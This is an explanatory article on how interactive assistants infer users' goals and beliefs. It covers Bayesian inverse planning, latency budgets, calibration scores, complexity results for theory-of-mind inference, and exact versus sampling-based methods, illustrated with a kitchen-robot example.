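# The computational cost of reasoning about human minds in interactive assistants

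## What an assistant infers about its user, and how quickly

An interactive assistant is a program or robot that helps a person with a task while the person is still doing it. Examples include household robots that fetch and carry, software agents that book flights, and chat assistants that answer in text or speech. People seldom tell an assistant everything it needs to know. Someone who asks for the big pan has a dish in mind and a belief, possibly mistaken, about which cupboard the pan is in. An assistant that infers the dish can also bring the lid, and one that infers the mistaken belief can mention that the pan is in the dishwasher.

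Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to someone and use them to explain or predict what that person does. In an assistant, it takes the form of mental-state inference, which means estimating the user's goals and beliefs from what the user does and says. This estimate takes time to compute, and it is useless if it arrives after the user no longer needs help. Designers have tried calculating it exactly, approximating it with a limited number of guesses, and training a neural network beforehand to produce it immediately. Other researchers doubt that assistants should do much of this inference, and would rather have them ask the user or do what the user said.

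### Planning in reverse

Inverse planning starts from a person's actions and infers which goals and beliefs would have made them sensible, reversing ordinary planning, which works out actions from a goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning*, by the MIT cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), is the standard statement of the idea. It opens with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, finished an errand, or be erratic. Because several mental causes fit the same action, the inference has to assign probabilities to them.

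Bayes' rule supplies them:

P(g | a, s) = P(a | g, s) × P(g | s) / Σ P(a | g′, s) × P(g′ | s)

Here g is a goal the user might have, a is the action the assistant has just observed, and s is the situation, such as the layout of the kitchen and what is already on the counter. The prior, P(g | s), is the probability of the goal before the assistant observes the action. The likelihood, P(a | g, s), is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way in that situation. The posterior, P(g | a, s), is the probability of the goal after the assistant observes the action. The denominator sums over every goal g′ in the model, which makes the posteriors add up to 1.

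The likelihood needs a theory of how people act. Perfect rationality is too strict a theory, because a single detour would then give the user's true goal a probability of zero. Baker and colleagues assumed instead that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best. The usual formula, which goes by the name of Boltzmann or softmax, is

P(a | g, s) = exp(β × Q(a, g, s)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′, g, s))

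Q(a, g, s) is the value of the action for that goal, defined as the negative of the expected effort of reaching the goal by way of that action. The sum runs over every action a′ open to the user, and β sets how reliably the user picks the best one. Suppose a user who wants tea can fill the kettle first, for a total of four units of effort, or fetch a cup first, for a total of five. The probability that the user fills the kettle first is 73% when β is 1, 95% when β is 3, and 50% when β is 0.

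The same method can infer beliefs if each hypothesis pairs a goal with a belief, instead of using the goal g alone. Opening an empty cupboard to get coffee makes sense for someone who thinks the coffee is in there, but not for someone who knows the cupboard is empty. Baker and colleagues left beliefs for later work. The agents in their study could see their whole surroundings, so their beliefs always matched reality.

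One experiment tested whether inverse planning models reach the same conclusions as human observers. Sixteen people watched animated dots move through small mazes towards one of three marked goals, and rated at various points how likely each goal was. The best model allowed the dot a small chance of switching goals at each step, and its probabilities correlated with the average ratings at 0.98. A model with one fixed goal reached only 0.83, because it had to treat every change of direction as noise. But a crude rule that picked whichever goal the latest movement pointed to reached 0.97, so the best model's high correlation is not strong evidence for inverse planning.

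The crude rule failed on trials where a dot moved around a wall that had a gap in it and then took a few ambiguous steps. People remembered the detour and rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, since a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The crude rule scored A and B about equally. A cue that takes little computation can therefore do almost as well as full inverse planning on average and still fail wherever the history matters. The 0.98 measures only agreement with human onlookers, because the dots had no goals beyond the ones the experimenters drew the paths towards.

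### Tea, coffee or soup

A household robot watches its user walk into the kitchen. Based on earlier mornings, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to tea, 0.3 to coffee and 0.2 to soup. The user fills the kettle and then takes a filter paper from a drawer.

| | Tea | Coffee | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of filling the kettle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
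| Posterior after the kettle | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood of taking a filter paper | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Posterior after the filter paper | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

The products in the third row add up to 0.49, and dividing each by 0.49 gives the fourth. That posterior then serves as the prior for the second action. (Multiplying step by step like this assumes that, given the goal and the current state of the kitchen, the earlier actions tell nothing further about the next one.)

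The kettle barely helps distinguish tea from coffee, since both need hot water. It mainly makes soup less likely. The filter paper is ten times as likely under coffee as under tea, so coffee becomes the more likely goal. A robot that went to get the tea after the first action would have followed the best estimate available at the time, but would probably have brought the wrong thing.

The arithmetic in the table takes almost no computation, but finding the likelihoods takes much more. To say that a tea drinker fills the kettle with probability 0.6, someone has to work out what making tea involves from this spot in this kitchen, how much effort it takes if the kettle comes first, and how much if something else does. Each of the six likelihoods above requires solving a planning problem of this kind.

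Inferring a goal takes little computation in a maze. Baker and colleagues used grids of 17 squares by nine, and a standard algorithm can find the best route to a goal from every square at once, so a single solution per goal covers every later step. In a kitchen, twenty objects that could each be in any of ten places make 10²⁰ arrangements, which is too many to solve in advance. The assistant has to plan afresh from wherever the user happens to be, for each hypothesis, after each action. Four possible beliefs about where the coffee is would turn the three goals into twelve hypotheses, and in general the exact calculation is intractable.

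Exact inference, as in the table, computes the posterior over every hypothesis in the model, with no approximation beyond the model itself. For the kitchen it returns 0.16, 0.82 and 0.02 every time. Only the calculation is exact, so the answer will be wrong if the user's real options include something the model omits, such as a hot-water bottle.

Sampling-based inference uses a limited number of weighted guesses, called particles. Suppose the assistant draws ten particles from the prior and gets five for tea, three for coffee and two for soup. It weights each by how well that goal predicts the two actions, and the totals reproduce the exact posterior. A less lucky draw of seven, one and two puts coffee at only 0.52. About one time in 35, the ten particles include no coffee at all, and further evidence for coffee, such as more filter papers, can't restore it unless the program has some way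 of making new guesses. Sampling is unnecessary with three hypotheses, but it becomes useful when there are thousands and the assistant has only enough compute to plan for fifty.

Amortized inference moves much of the computation to training. A designer trains a network on many simulated or recorded kitchen episodes until it maps "kettle, then filter paper" directly to three probabilities. Each later inference takes one pass through the network, whether the user is making coffee or a five-course dinner. The simulator or the people in the recordings still had to solve the planning problems to produce those episodes. The network's accuracy in a new kitchen depends on how closely that kitchen resembles the ones it was trained on.

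### How long an assistant has

A latency budget is the time an assistant may take before its answer or action comes too late to be useful. Conversation has one of the tightest latency budgets. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reports a typical gap of around 200 milliseconds between one speaker and the next, although a person needs 600 milliseconds or more to prepare a single word. Listeners must therefore begin composing a reply before the other person has finished, based on a guess about how the sentence will end.

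The gap before a reply varies by language, but not enough to give engineers useful extra time. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* summarizes a comparison of answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages, which found a mean gap of 208 milliseconds, with Japanese speakers at 7 and Danish speakers at 469. *Human turn-taking development* cites a more recent study of 24 languages with a mean of 59 milliseconds. Levinson and Torreira associate gaps of 700 milliseconds or more with refusals and other unwelcome replies, so a voice assistant that pauses for a second to reason about its user may seem reluctant.

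People tolerate longer delays on screens. *Time Scales of UX* (Nielsen, 2024) restates three limits that the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen has long taught: a response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within 1 second keeps a train of thought going, and after 10 seconds attention drifts. Shneiderman's 1984 review of the early experiments found that frequent users prefer responses within a second for most tasks, but that error rates rise when responses come too quickly or too slowly.

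In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with the same chatbot, which began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds depending on the group. The 2-second group rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than the other groups did. The delay was artificial and the chatbot did no extra thinking during it, so the result concerns people's impressions of the answers. Still, it suggests that a chat assistant can often take nine seconds to work out what a user wants if it needs that long.

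Voice assistants have less time to reason. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) gives a medical phone agent one second to start replying. Noticing that the caller has stopped and transcribing the words takes 150 to 300 milliseconds, and producing the first sound of the reply takes another 100 to 200. That leaves the language model about 500 milliseconds to produce its first token (a word or piece of a word). *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a safety study of similar agents, switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning on the grounds that deployed voice systems cannot tolerate such long and variable delays. Systems can reply within a second when they only have to talk. *HiThink Turn* (2026), for example, reports an end-to-end time of 0.625 seconds.

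Voice assistants exceed the time budget for a reply when they have to carry out a task. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice systems on recorded requests that required calling software tools, for example to search for flights or change payments. On average, the systems took between 3.9 and 8.8 seconds to say their first word and between 4.3 and 10.1 seconds to deliver the result, even though the tools were dummies that replied instantly.

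One of the recordings shows how acting too early can cause errors. The speaker asks about flights to Rome on June 1, then corrects this to Milan on June 3. Google's Gemini Live 3.1, the fastest system overall, launched its search 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished, and it searched for Rome. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime waited until 2.55 seconds after the speaker finished and was the only one of the six systems to get both corrections right. Waiting does not always prevent the error, however. The slowest system also ended up with Rome, because its speech recognizer had finalized the first version of the sentence before the correction came.

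In text chat, the delay depends mainly on how much the model reasons before it answers. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) reports that in one test of GPT-5, the median wait for the first token was 0.9 seconds at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.3 seconds at the highest. The range across commercial models in late 2026 is wider. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, GPT-5.5 Instant starts its answer after 1.95 seconds and Kimi K3.1 Pro after 145 seconds.

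Remembering the user also takes time. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched off took 1.3 seconds to produce its first token when given about 50,000 tokens of input, and 17.4 seconds when given about 850,000. An assistant that rereads months of conversation to work out what someone probably wants will exceed most of these budgets before it starts inferring anything.

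A software agent's delays add up because each step waits for the one before. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for language models, estimates that a small model on an ordinary graphics processor writes a token in about two milliseconds. A turn of a thousand tokens then takes two to three seconds, and a customer-service case of fifteen turns takes half a minute. For agents that run for hours, Nielsen's *Slow AI* (2025) recommends asking clarifying questions before the run starts, since a wrong assumption about what the user meant can waste the whole run. The accuracy of the first inference matters far more in these runs than a few seconds of delay.

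When a user puts the kettle on, a household robot has to fetch the coffee before the user would reach for it, but nobody expects it to respond within 200 milliseconds. If the water takes three minutes to boil and the robot needs one minute to find the tin, it has two minutes to infer that the user wants coffee. If the user is already walking to the cupboard, it may have only two seconds.

### Delay, computation and money

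The time a user waits for an inference, the total computation it requires, and the money it costs are different quantities, but they are easy to confuse.

*Late but Valuable* (2026), which counts a model's answer only if it is valid and arrives before a deadline, splits the delay into queueing, the time to the first token, and the time to generate the rest. If the first token comes at time t₀ and the model then writes r tokens a second, an answer of n tokens is complete at t₀ + n/r. On the figures above, a voice agent that takes two milliseconds a token and has 500 milliseconds before it must speak can write at most 250 tokens of private reasoning. That is fewer than 200 words to consider who the caller is, what they want and what they have misunderstood, and the time the model needs to read the conversation lowers the limit further.

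Total computation can be far larger than the wait suggests. Testing a thousand hypotheses on a thousand processors takes about as long as testing one hypothesis on one processor, but uses about a thousand times the computation. A trained network answers in an instant after weeks of training. An assistant can also compute while the user reads and types. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) models this time as a fixed pause for reading plus the time needed to type at 30 to 60 words a minute. Typing a twenty-word message at 40 words a minute takes half a minute, and the assistant can compute during that time without adding to the delay, provided the results are still relevant when the message arrives.

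A model that costs less can take longer. In Artificial Analysis' figures for November 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash costs 13 cents and takes 51 minutes per benchmark task, while Meta's Muse Spark Open costs $2.02 and takes six minutes. Calling one method of inference "cheaper" than another therefore means little without specifying which of the three measures is lower.

### Whether the probabilities deserve trust

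A fast estimate is useful only if the assistant can tell when to act on it. That depends on calibration, which is how closely the assistant's stated probabilities match how often its inferences turn out to be true. When a calibrated assistant gives a goal a probability of 0.8, the user has that goal about 80% of the time. A reliability curve plots observed frequency against stated probability. A calibrated assistant's curve follows the diagonal, while an overconfident assistant's curve falls below it at high probabilities.

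The curve doesn't show whether an estimate is informative. A robot that ignored its cameras and gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 every morning would stay on the diagonal as long as the user's habits held, but it would be no help. Scoring rules also reward an estimate for being informative. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each stated probability and what happened (1 for the true goal, 0 for the others). The log score used here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the assistant gave to the true goal. Lower is better for both, and in practice one averages them over many occasions.

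The exact posterior after the filter paper is 0.16, 0.82 and 0.02, whereas a hasty approximation might give 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01.

| | Brier, user wanted coffee | Brier, user wanted tea | Log, user wanted coffee | Log, user wanted tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.06 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| Hasty approximation | 0.001 | 1.9 | 0.03 | 3.9 |

The hasty estimate scores better than the exact posterior when the user does want coffee, but worse on average. If the model of the user is right, coffee is the true goal on about 82% of mornings like this one, and the average log score is roughly 0.55 for the exact posterior and 0.76 for the approximation, where lower is better. The average Brier scores are closer, at 0.31 and 0.35, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A designer who worries about rare, confident errors therefore has reason to prefer the log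 score. It becomes infinite if the assistant gives the true goal a probability of zero, as a sampler with no coffee particles would when the user wants coffee.

The gap of about 0.2 between the two log averages is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation. It equals Σ P(g) × ln(P(g)/Q(g)), where P is now the exact posterior and Q is the approximation. It is zero only when the two are identical. Researchers like it because they can compute it without learning what the user wanted, as long as the problem is small enough to solve exactly.

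The divergence measures what the approximation lost, but it doesn't test the model itself. Suppose this user lines a tea strainer with filter paper every morning. The likelihood of 0.05 is then badly wrong. This is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of the user and how the user really behaves. A sampler could match the exact posterior to three decimal places, with a divergence near zero, and the assistant would still bring coffee to a tea drinker every day. Only a record of what the user actually wanted would reveal the error.

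## The case for exact inference over a small set of possibilities

The kitchen robot needed only three hypotheses because it considered only what its user wanted. Suppose it also tracks ten things she might be right or wrong about, such as whether there is milk in the fridge and whether the coffee is in its usual cupboard. Ten yes-or-no beliefs make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and pairing each with three goals gives 3,072 hypotheses. If the robot takes 10 milliseconds to work out what a person with a given goal and set of beliefs would do next, it needs about 31 seconds to check every hypothesis against each action it observes.

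Inference that takes 31 seconds per action fits into the two minutes available while the kettle boils, but not into the two seconds available once the user is walking to the cupboard. The robot also needs her to pause between actions. If she does something every five seconds, it falls another 26 seconds behind each time.

When exact inference is slow, the cause is usually the number of hypotheses. Each additional yes-or-no belief doubles that number, so with twenty beliefs there would be 3.1 million hypotheses, and inference would take almost nine hours per action.

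The planning run behind each hypothesis also takes time, but hypotheses can often share one. Someone making tea behaves the same way whether or not she thinks there is soup in the freezer, so a single run covers both cases. If only four of the ten beliefs matter to each goal, the robot needs 3 × 2⁴ = 48 planning runs instead of 3,072. Those runs take half a second in total, and the posterior is still exact.

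Each posterior becomes the next prior, so a new action requires only one more pass through the hypotheses, however many actions came before. This holds even if the user can change goals. Three goals over ten actions make 59,049 possible sequences, but the robot only has to track the probability that each goal is the current one. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) shows that all three models in Baker and colleagues' maze study can be solved efficiently, including the one in which the goal may change at every step.

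Reasoning about beliefs about beliefs takes far more computation if the robot lists every possibility. A user who thinks the robot has understood that she wants coffee may leave the tin for it to fetch. If her guess about the robot's conclusion could be any of the 3,072 hypotheses, each hypothesis about her splits into 3,072. The robot would then have 9.4 million hypotheses to check, which would take 26 hours per action. Adding what she thinks the robot thinks she thinks would increase the time to more than nine years.

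### What complexity theory has proved

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. The known methods for NP-hard problems take exponential time or worse in the worst case.

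*Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) illustrates the difference with a computer that takes a hundredth of a millisecond per step.

| Size of input (n) | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 millisecond | 10 milliseconds |
| 20 | 4 milliseconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 50 | 25 milliseconds | about 357 years |
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 4 × 10¹⁷ years |

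A computer a thousand times faster would let an exponential method handle inputs only about ten units larger in the same time.

Inferring one goal at a time is tractable in the maze models, but people often pursue several goals at once. In Blokpoel's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble, then watches him reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar. She infers that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. When Blokpoel allowed any number of simultaneous goals, inference became NP-hard.

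The proof starts from 3SAT, a puzzle already known to be NP-hard. The task is to decide whether any setting of a list of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a second list, where each condition has a form like "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". Blokpoel turned each variable into a goal that a person either has or lacks, and each condition into an action that the person takes only if the condition holds. Anyone who could always find the goals that explain the actions could therefore solve the puzzle.

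Blokpoel and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, then asked which restrictions would make the problem tractable again. They distinguished the number of goals a person pursues at once from the number of values each goal can take. The boy has two simultaneous goals. The goal of satisfying his hunger has three values (he is very, fairly or slightly hungry), and the goal of eating something sweet has two (yes or no). Zeppi and Blokpoel list the main results:

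| What is limited | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, options for each action, and simultaneous goals | No |
| Observed actions, options for each action, and values per goal | No |
| Simultaneous goals and values per goal | Yes |
| Values per goal, when one explanation is clearly the most probable | Yes |

"Tractable" has a slightly looser meaning than usual in this table. The running time may grow very quickly with the limited quantities, as long as it grows only polynomially with everything else. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, illustrate this with the travelling salesperson problem, which involves finding a short route through many cities. It is NP-hard in general, but almost trivial if the cities lie on a circle, and still fairly easy if only a few lie inside it.

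Designers need to limit the possible goals, because watching fewer actions or working in a kitchen where the user has fewer options is not enough. Five simultaneous goals with three possible values each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations, while five with a thousand values each make 10¹⁵, regardless of how many actions the robot has seen.

The last row of the table is less useful than it looks, because whether one explanation stands out depends on what the user does, which the designer can't control. In the kitchen example, tea had a probability of only 0.61 after the kettle, and coffee reached 0.82 only after the filter paper. Exact inference has this guarantee only when the user's behavior is already clear, not when it is ambiguous and careful inference would help most.

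### Why a rough answer can be just as hard

Approximate inference is also hard in the worst case, even though an assistant rarely needs the exact number. The robot might fetch the coffee at 0.8 as readily as at 0.82. *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (Dagum and Luby, 1993) proves the result in its title. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) states that approximation "in any sense" is NP-hard even with only one piece of evidence. The result concerns models that allow probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, which the softmax formula can produce. With β at 3, an action that costs ten units of effort more than the best one has a probability of about one in ten trillion.

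"Approximation" can also mean several things. In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2013) distinguish an explanation that is almost as probable as the best one, an explanation that resembles the best one, and a method that will probably find the best one. If the best explanation is that the user wants coffee with milk, the first might be that the user wants tea, the second that the user wants black coffee, and the third a program that answers "coffee with milk" 95 times out of 100. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in another, so a robot that settles for tea because it is almost as probable as coffee with milk will still bring the wrong drink.

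One sampling method picks random values for the unobserved variables, finds the best explanation given those values, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. In general, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of unobserved variables. A few samples are enough if each variable has few possible values, the connections between variables are mostly local, and the unobserved variables rarely change which explanation is best. But the first two conditions also make it fast to find the best explanation exactly, and the sampler relies on that speed because it has to find an exact best explanation for every sample.

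These results concern the worst case for sampling, as Blokpoel's do for exact inference, so neither set shows that the method is slow in practice. But they do weaken the common argument that designers have to use sampling because exact inference is NP-hard. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues (2011), in *Intentional communication*, point out that when a few samples work well in simulations, the finding holds only for inputs with some special property that the sampler exploits. A designer who knows the property should check whether it also makes exact inference fast.

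### Beliefs about beliefs

The 26-hour figure above suggests that theory of mind takes so much computation because of nesting. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) tested this in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, using dynamic epistemic logic. The logic describes a situation as a set of possible worlds and records which of them each person considers possible. Given a starting situation and a series of actions, their problem is to determine whether a statement such as "the user believes that the robot believes the tin is empty" is true at the end.

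The problem has been proved PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes all of NP.

The problem is NP-hard even for statements with a single "believes", so limiting the depth of nesting doesn't make it tractable. It becomes tractable, at any depth, if there are few actions and few alternative versions of each. Suppose the robot moves the coffee tin while the user may or may not be looking. That action has two versions, one she saw and one she missed, and it can double the number of worlds. Ten such actions can multiply the worlds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If each has four versions, the factor can be over a million. Four was the most versions any action had in one set of formal models of standard psychology tests.

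This fits the kitchen calculation. In the logic, evaluating one more "believes that" means following one more set of links between existing worlds. The robot takes 26 hours because it lists a separate hypothesis for every nested belief the user might have. If the designer can rule out most of those beliefs in advance, for example by assuming the user believes either that the robot understood her or that it didn't, the original 3,072 only doubles.

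People also find deep nesting hard. Van de Pol and colleagues' 2018 article cites several studies in which performance drops sharply from the fourth level. The cause may be limited working memory, which would be no obstacle for a computer.

Nesting causes a different difficulty when an assistant acts to be understood. Van Rooij and colleagues compared a receiver, who infers what a gesture means, with a sender, who chooses a gesture that the receiver will interpret correctly. The receiver's problem is tractable if the sender has few practical goals and few things to communicate. Under those limits, the sender's problem is tractable only if the sequence of actions is also short. The sender may have to simulate the receiver's inference for every sequence it considers. A robot with ten possible moves that plans three moves ahead has 1,000 sequences to test.

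### The advantages of a short list

The hardness results cover every input a model allows, but no assistant will encounter most of those inputs. For an agent with a narrow task, it therefore matters little that the general problem is NP-hard. An agent that handles flight changes, for example, may only have to distinguish customers who want to rebook, cancel, get a refund or add a bag. A few dozen hypotheses cover those goals and the most likely misunderstandings about the fare rules. If each takes 10 milliseconds to evaluate, fifty take half a second on one processor and less on several.

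Exact inference also keeps every possibility on its list, while a sampler with too few particles can drop some. It uses no random draws, so the same actions always lead to the same answer, which makes faults much easier to reproduce.

When the robot brings the wrong drink, an engineer can look up every hypothesis, its prior, and the likelihood of each action under it. For the user who lines her tea strainer with filter paper, the engineer would find that the model assigned that action a likelihood of only 0.05 if she is making tea, and could correct the number. A network that maps actions directly to probabilities has no such number to correct, so an engineer would typically retrain it on more examples.

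The most persuasive argument for exact inference is that it helps designers diagnose an assistant's mistakes, even if they would never put it into a product. Without an exact posterior for comparison, they can't easily tell whether the sampler used too few particles or the model of the user was wrong, and these causes need quite different fixes. They can separate the two cleanly only on problems small enough to solve exactly.

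### Inferring goals and beliefs together

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) introduces LaBToM, a system that does exact inference over goals and beliefs at once. In a small maze game, a player tries to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be inside closed boxes. The contents of the boxes are hidden from both LaBToM and the player, though the player may have a hunch. LaBToM infers from the player's actions which gem the player wants, what the player believes about the boxes, and what is really in them.

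Beliefs in this game are a matter of degree. A player may think that the key is probably in box 1 without being sure. Each hypothesis about the player's belief is therefore itself a set of probabilities, one for each possible arrangement of the keys, and there are infinitely many such sets. LaBToM makes the list finite by dividing the player's confidence into k equal units and considering every way of distributing them over the n arrangements. The number of ways is

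C(n + k − 1, k) = (n + k − 1)! / (k! × (n − 1)!)

With three arrangements and three units, there are ten possible beliefs. The player can put all three units on one arrangement (three ways), two on one and one on another (six ways), or one on each (one way). Multiplying by four gems and three possible actual arrangements gives 120 hypotheses, the smallest case in the study. The largest case has nine arrangements, which give 165 beliefs and 5,940 hypotheses.

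Three units are coarse, since the player can only be a third, two thirds or completely sure of anything. With ten units and ten arrangements, confidence moves in steps of 10%, but there are 92,378 possible beliefs. With four gems and ten actual arrangements, that makes 3.7 million hypotheses. The largest case in the study took about 20 seconds per action. At the same time per hypothesis, 3.7 million hypotheses would take three and a half hours per action.

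After each move, LaBToM does the following for every hypothesis:

1. It simulates how the move changes the maze.
2. It updates the player's supposed belief, ruling out any arrangement that contradicts what the player can now see, such as an empty box.
3. It estimates how costly each possible move would have been for a player with that goal and belief. To do this, it finds the shortest route to the gem under each arrangement the player considers possible, and averages the lengths according to the player's confidence.
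4. It converts the costs into probabilities with the softmax formula, and multiplies the hypothesis's weight by the probability of the move the player actually made. It then multiplies again by the probability of whatever LaBToM itself has just observed.

Dividing each weight by the total gives the posterior. The shortest routes depend only on the gem and the arrangement, so LaBToM computes each route once and reuses it for every belief. The averaging in step 3 simplifies the player's planning by assuming that the player will learn the truth right after the next move, so it undervalues moves whose only purpose is to gain information. The inference is exact for a player who plans in this simplified way.

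LaBToM can then use the posterior to score ordinary sentences about the player. A language model translates a sentence such as "the player thinks there might be a key in box 2" into a logical formula. In these formulas, "might" means that the player gives the claim a probability of at least 0.2, and "believes" means at least 0.75. LaBToM then adds up the weights of the hypotheses in which the formula is true and adjusts the result so that a sentence with no evidence either way scores 0.5.

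In one maze, the player first walks away from box 3, and LaBToM gives a score above 0.5 to the sentence "The player believes that box 3 is empty". The player then opens box 2, finds nothing and heads back towards box 3, and the score falls. The score for the claim that the player *initially* believed box 3 was empty falls less sharply, because the player may have been convinced that it was empty or may merely have thought box 2 a better bet. Human raters changed their judgments in the same way. An assistant that kept only its best guess would have had to drop one of these two explanations.

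Across 20 mazes, LaBToM's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average ratings of about 190 people. The correlation rose to 0.81 when the researchers supplied the correct formulas, so mistranslated sentences account for some of the disagreement. GPT-4o reached 0.52 at best, but it is a 2024 model and a poor guide to current ones. As in Baker and colleagues' experiment with dots, these correlations measure only agreement with human onlookers.

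Exact inference can match human judgments poorly if the designer leaves relevant possibilities off the list. In an earlier paper, *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), Ying and colleagues assumed that the player knew where all the keys were. This removed false and uncertain beliefs from the list, leaving only the combinations of goal and actual arrangement. The assumption was correct for the players in that study, and the model's correlations with human judgments were 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. When the team applied the same assumption to LaBToM's players, who could be ignorant or mistaken, the correlation for beliefs was 0.10, even though the calculation was exact in both cases.

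### Who writes the list

The rules of the maze game define the possible goals, because the player wants one of four gems. A household robot has no such list of what people might want in a kitchen. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang et al., 2024) observes that computational models of goal inference have generally assumed a small, fixed set of goals and estimated how likely each one is. These models don't explain how anyone comes up with plausible goals to consider.

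The complexity results make this gap more serious. Zeppi and Blokpoel note that every known route to tractability requires each goal to have few possible values. In looking for something that could keep that number small for people, they examined the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's proposal that imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike and therefore easier to interpret. Norms can plausibly reduce the number of things people do and make it clearer what each action means. But even people with all the same goals may have an enormous number of them, and Zeppi and Blokpoel found no known social process that limits the number of possible goals. The alternative is a mental process that picks out the relevant goals, and philosophers have struggled for decades to explain how that could work.

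Designers can deliberately limit what users can accomplish, a kind of limit that Zeppi and Blokpoel could not find in culture. If a booking site has only five buttons, an assistant built into it can reasonably list five goals. The case for exact inference is most convincing here. A chat assistant with an empty text box has no such limit, and a household robot is somewhere in between.

Bayes' rule does not reveal when the true goal is missing from the list. Suppose the user in the kitchen wants to fill a hot-water bottle. After she fills the kettle, the robot assigns probabilities of 0.61 to tea, 0.31 to coffee and 0.08 to soup. Then she takes a towel out of a drawer. This is unlikely under all three goals, but tea drinkers occasionally wipe up a spill, so the model gives the towel a likelihood of 0.02 under tea and 0.01 under the others. The posterior for tea rises to 0.76. The robot becomes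 more confident in tea after an action that was unlikely under every listed goal, because the probabilities of those goals have to add up to 1.

The formal version of goal inference in van Rooij and colleagues' article allows the answer that no plausible goal can be found, but only if every combination of goals has a probability of exactly zero. Under the softmax formula, every action has a nonzero probability under every goal, so this answer never occurs.

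A better warning sign is a low denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the probability that the model as a whole assigned to the action. For the towel it is about 0.016. It is hard to decide how low is too low, because in a kitchen with a hundred objects even an ordinary action may have a probability of one in a hundred.

The designer can also add a fourth hypothesis, "something else", with a prior of 0.05. It has no plan from which to derive likelihoods, so the designer has to make them up. Suppose every action has a likelihood of 0.1 under "something else". After the kettle and the towel, its posterior is only 0.06. If the user then does two more things that each have a probability of only 0.01 under every listed goal, the posterior rises to 0.40 and then 0.87. The robot then has good reason to stop and ask, although the hot-water bottle may already be full.

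Adding the hot-water bottle to the list would solve the problem for this user. It would also add 1,024 hypotheses, one for each combination of the ten beliefs, and about ten seconds of computation per action unless hypotheses shared planning runs. The designer would also have had to think of hot-water bottles beforehand.

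## The case for sampling as the user acts

Few of the 3,072 hypotheses about the kitchen are worth running the planner on. Once the user has filled the kettle, the robot gains little by working out what she would do if she wanted soup, thought the milk was finished and had the wrong cupboard in mind for the coffee. Advocates of sampling propose that an assistant spend its computation on the few explanations that fit what the user has done so far, and return to the others only if she does something that makes them plausible. For example, the robot can ignore the possibility that she wants a hot-water bottle until she takes a towel out of the drawer.

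The usual tool is a particle filter, also known as sequential Monte Carlo. It keeps a fixed number of weighted guesses and revises them after each new observation, so the work per action depends on the number of guesses, not the number of possible hypotheses.

### How a particle filter works

The program first proposes guesses, such as the ten particles drawn earlier from the robot's prior: five for tea, three for coffee and two for soup. It then extends each guess by adding enough of a plan to predict the user's next action. A tea particle might hold the plan "fill the kettle, then get a cup".

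When the user acts, the program multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that action under the particle's goal and plan. After the kettle and the filter paper, each tea particle has a weight of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, each coffee particle 0.25 and each soup particle 0.01. The three coffee particles together have 82% of the total weight.

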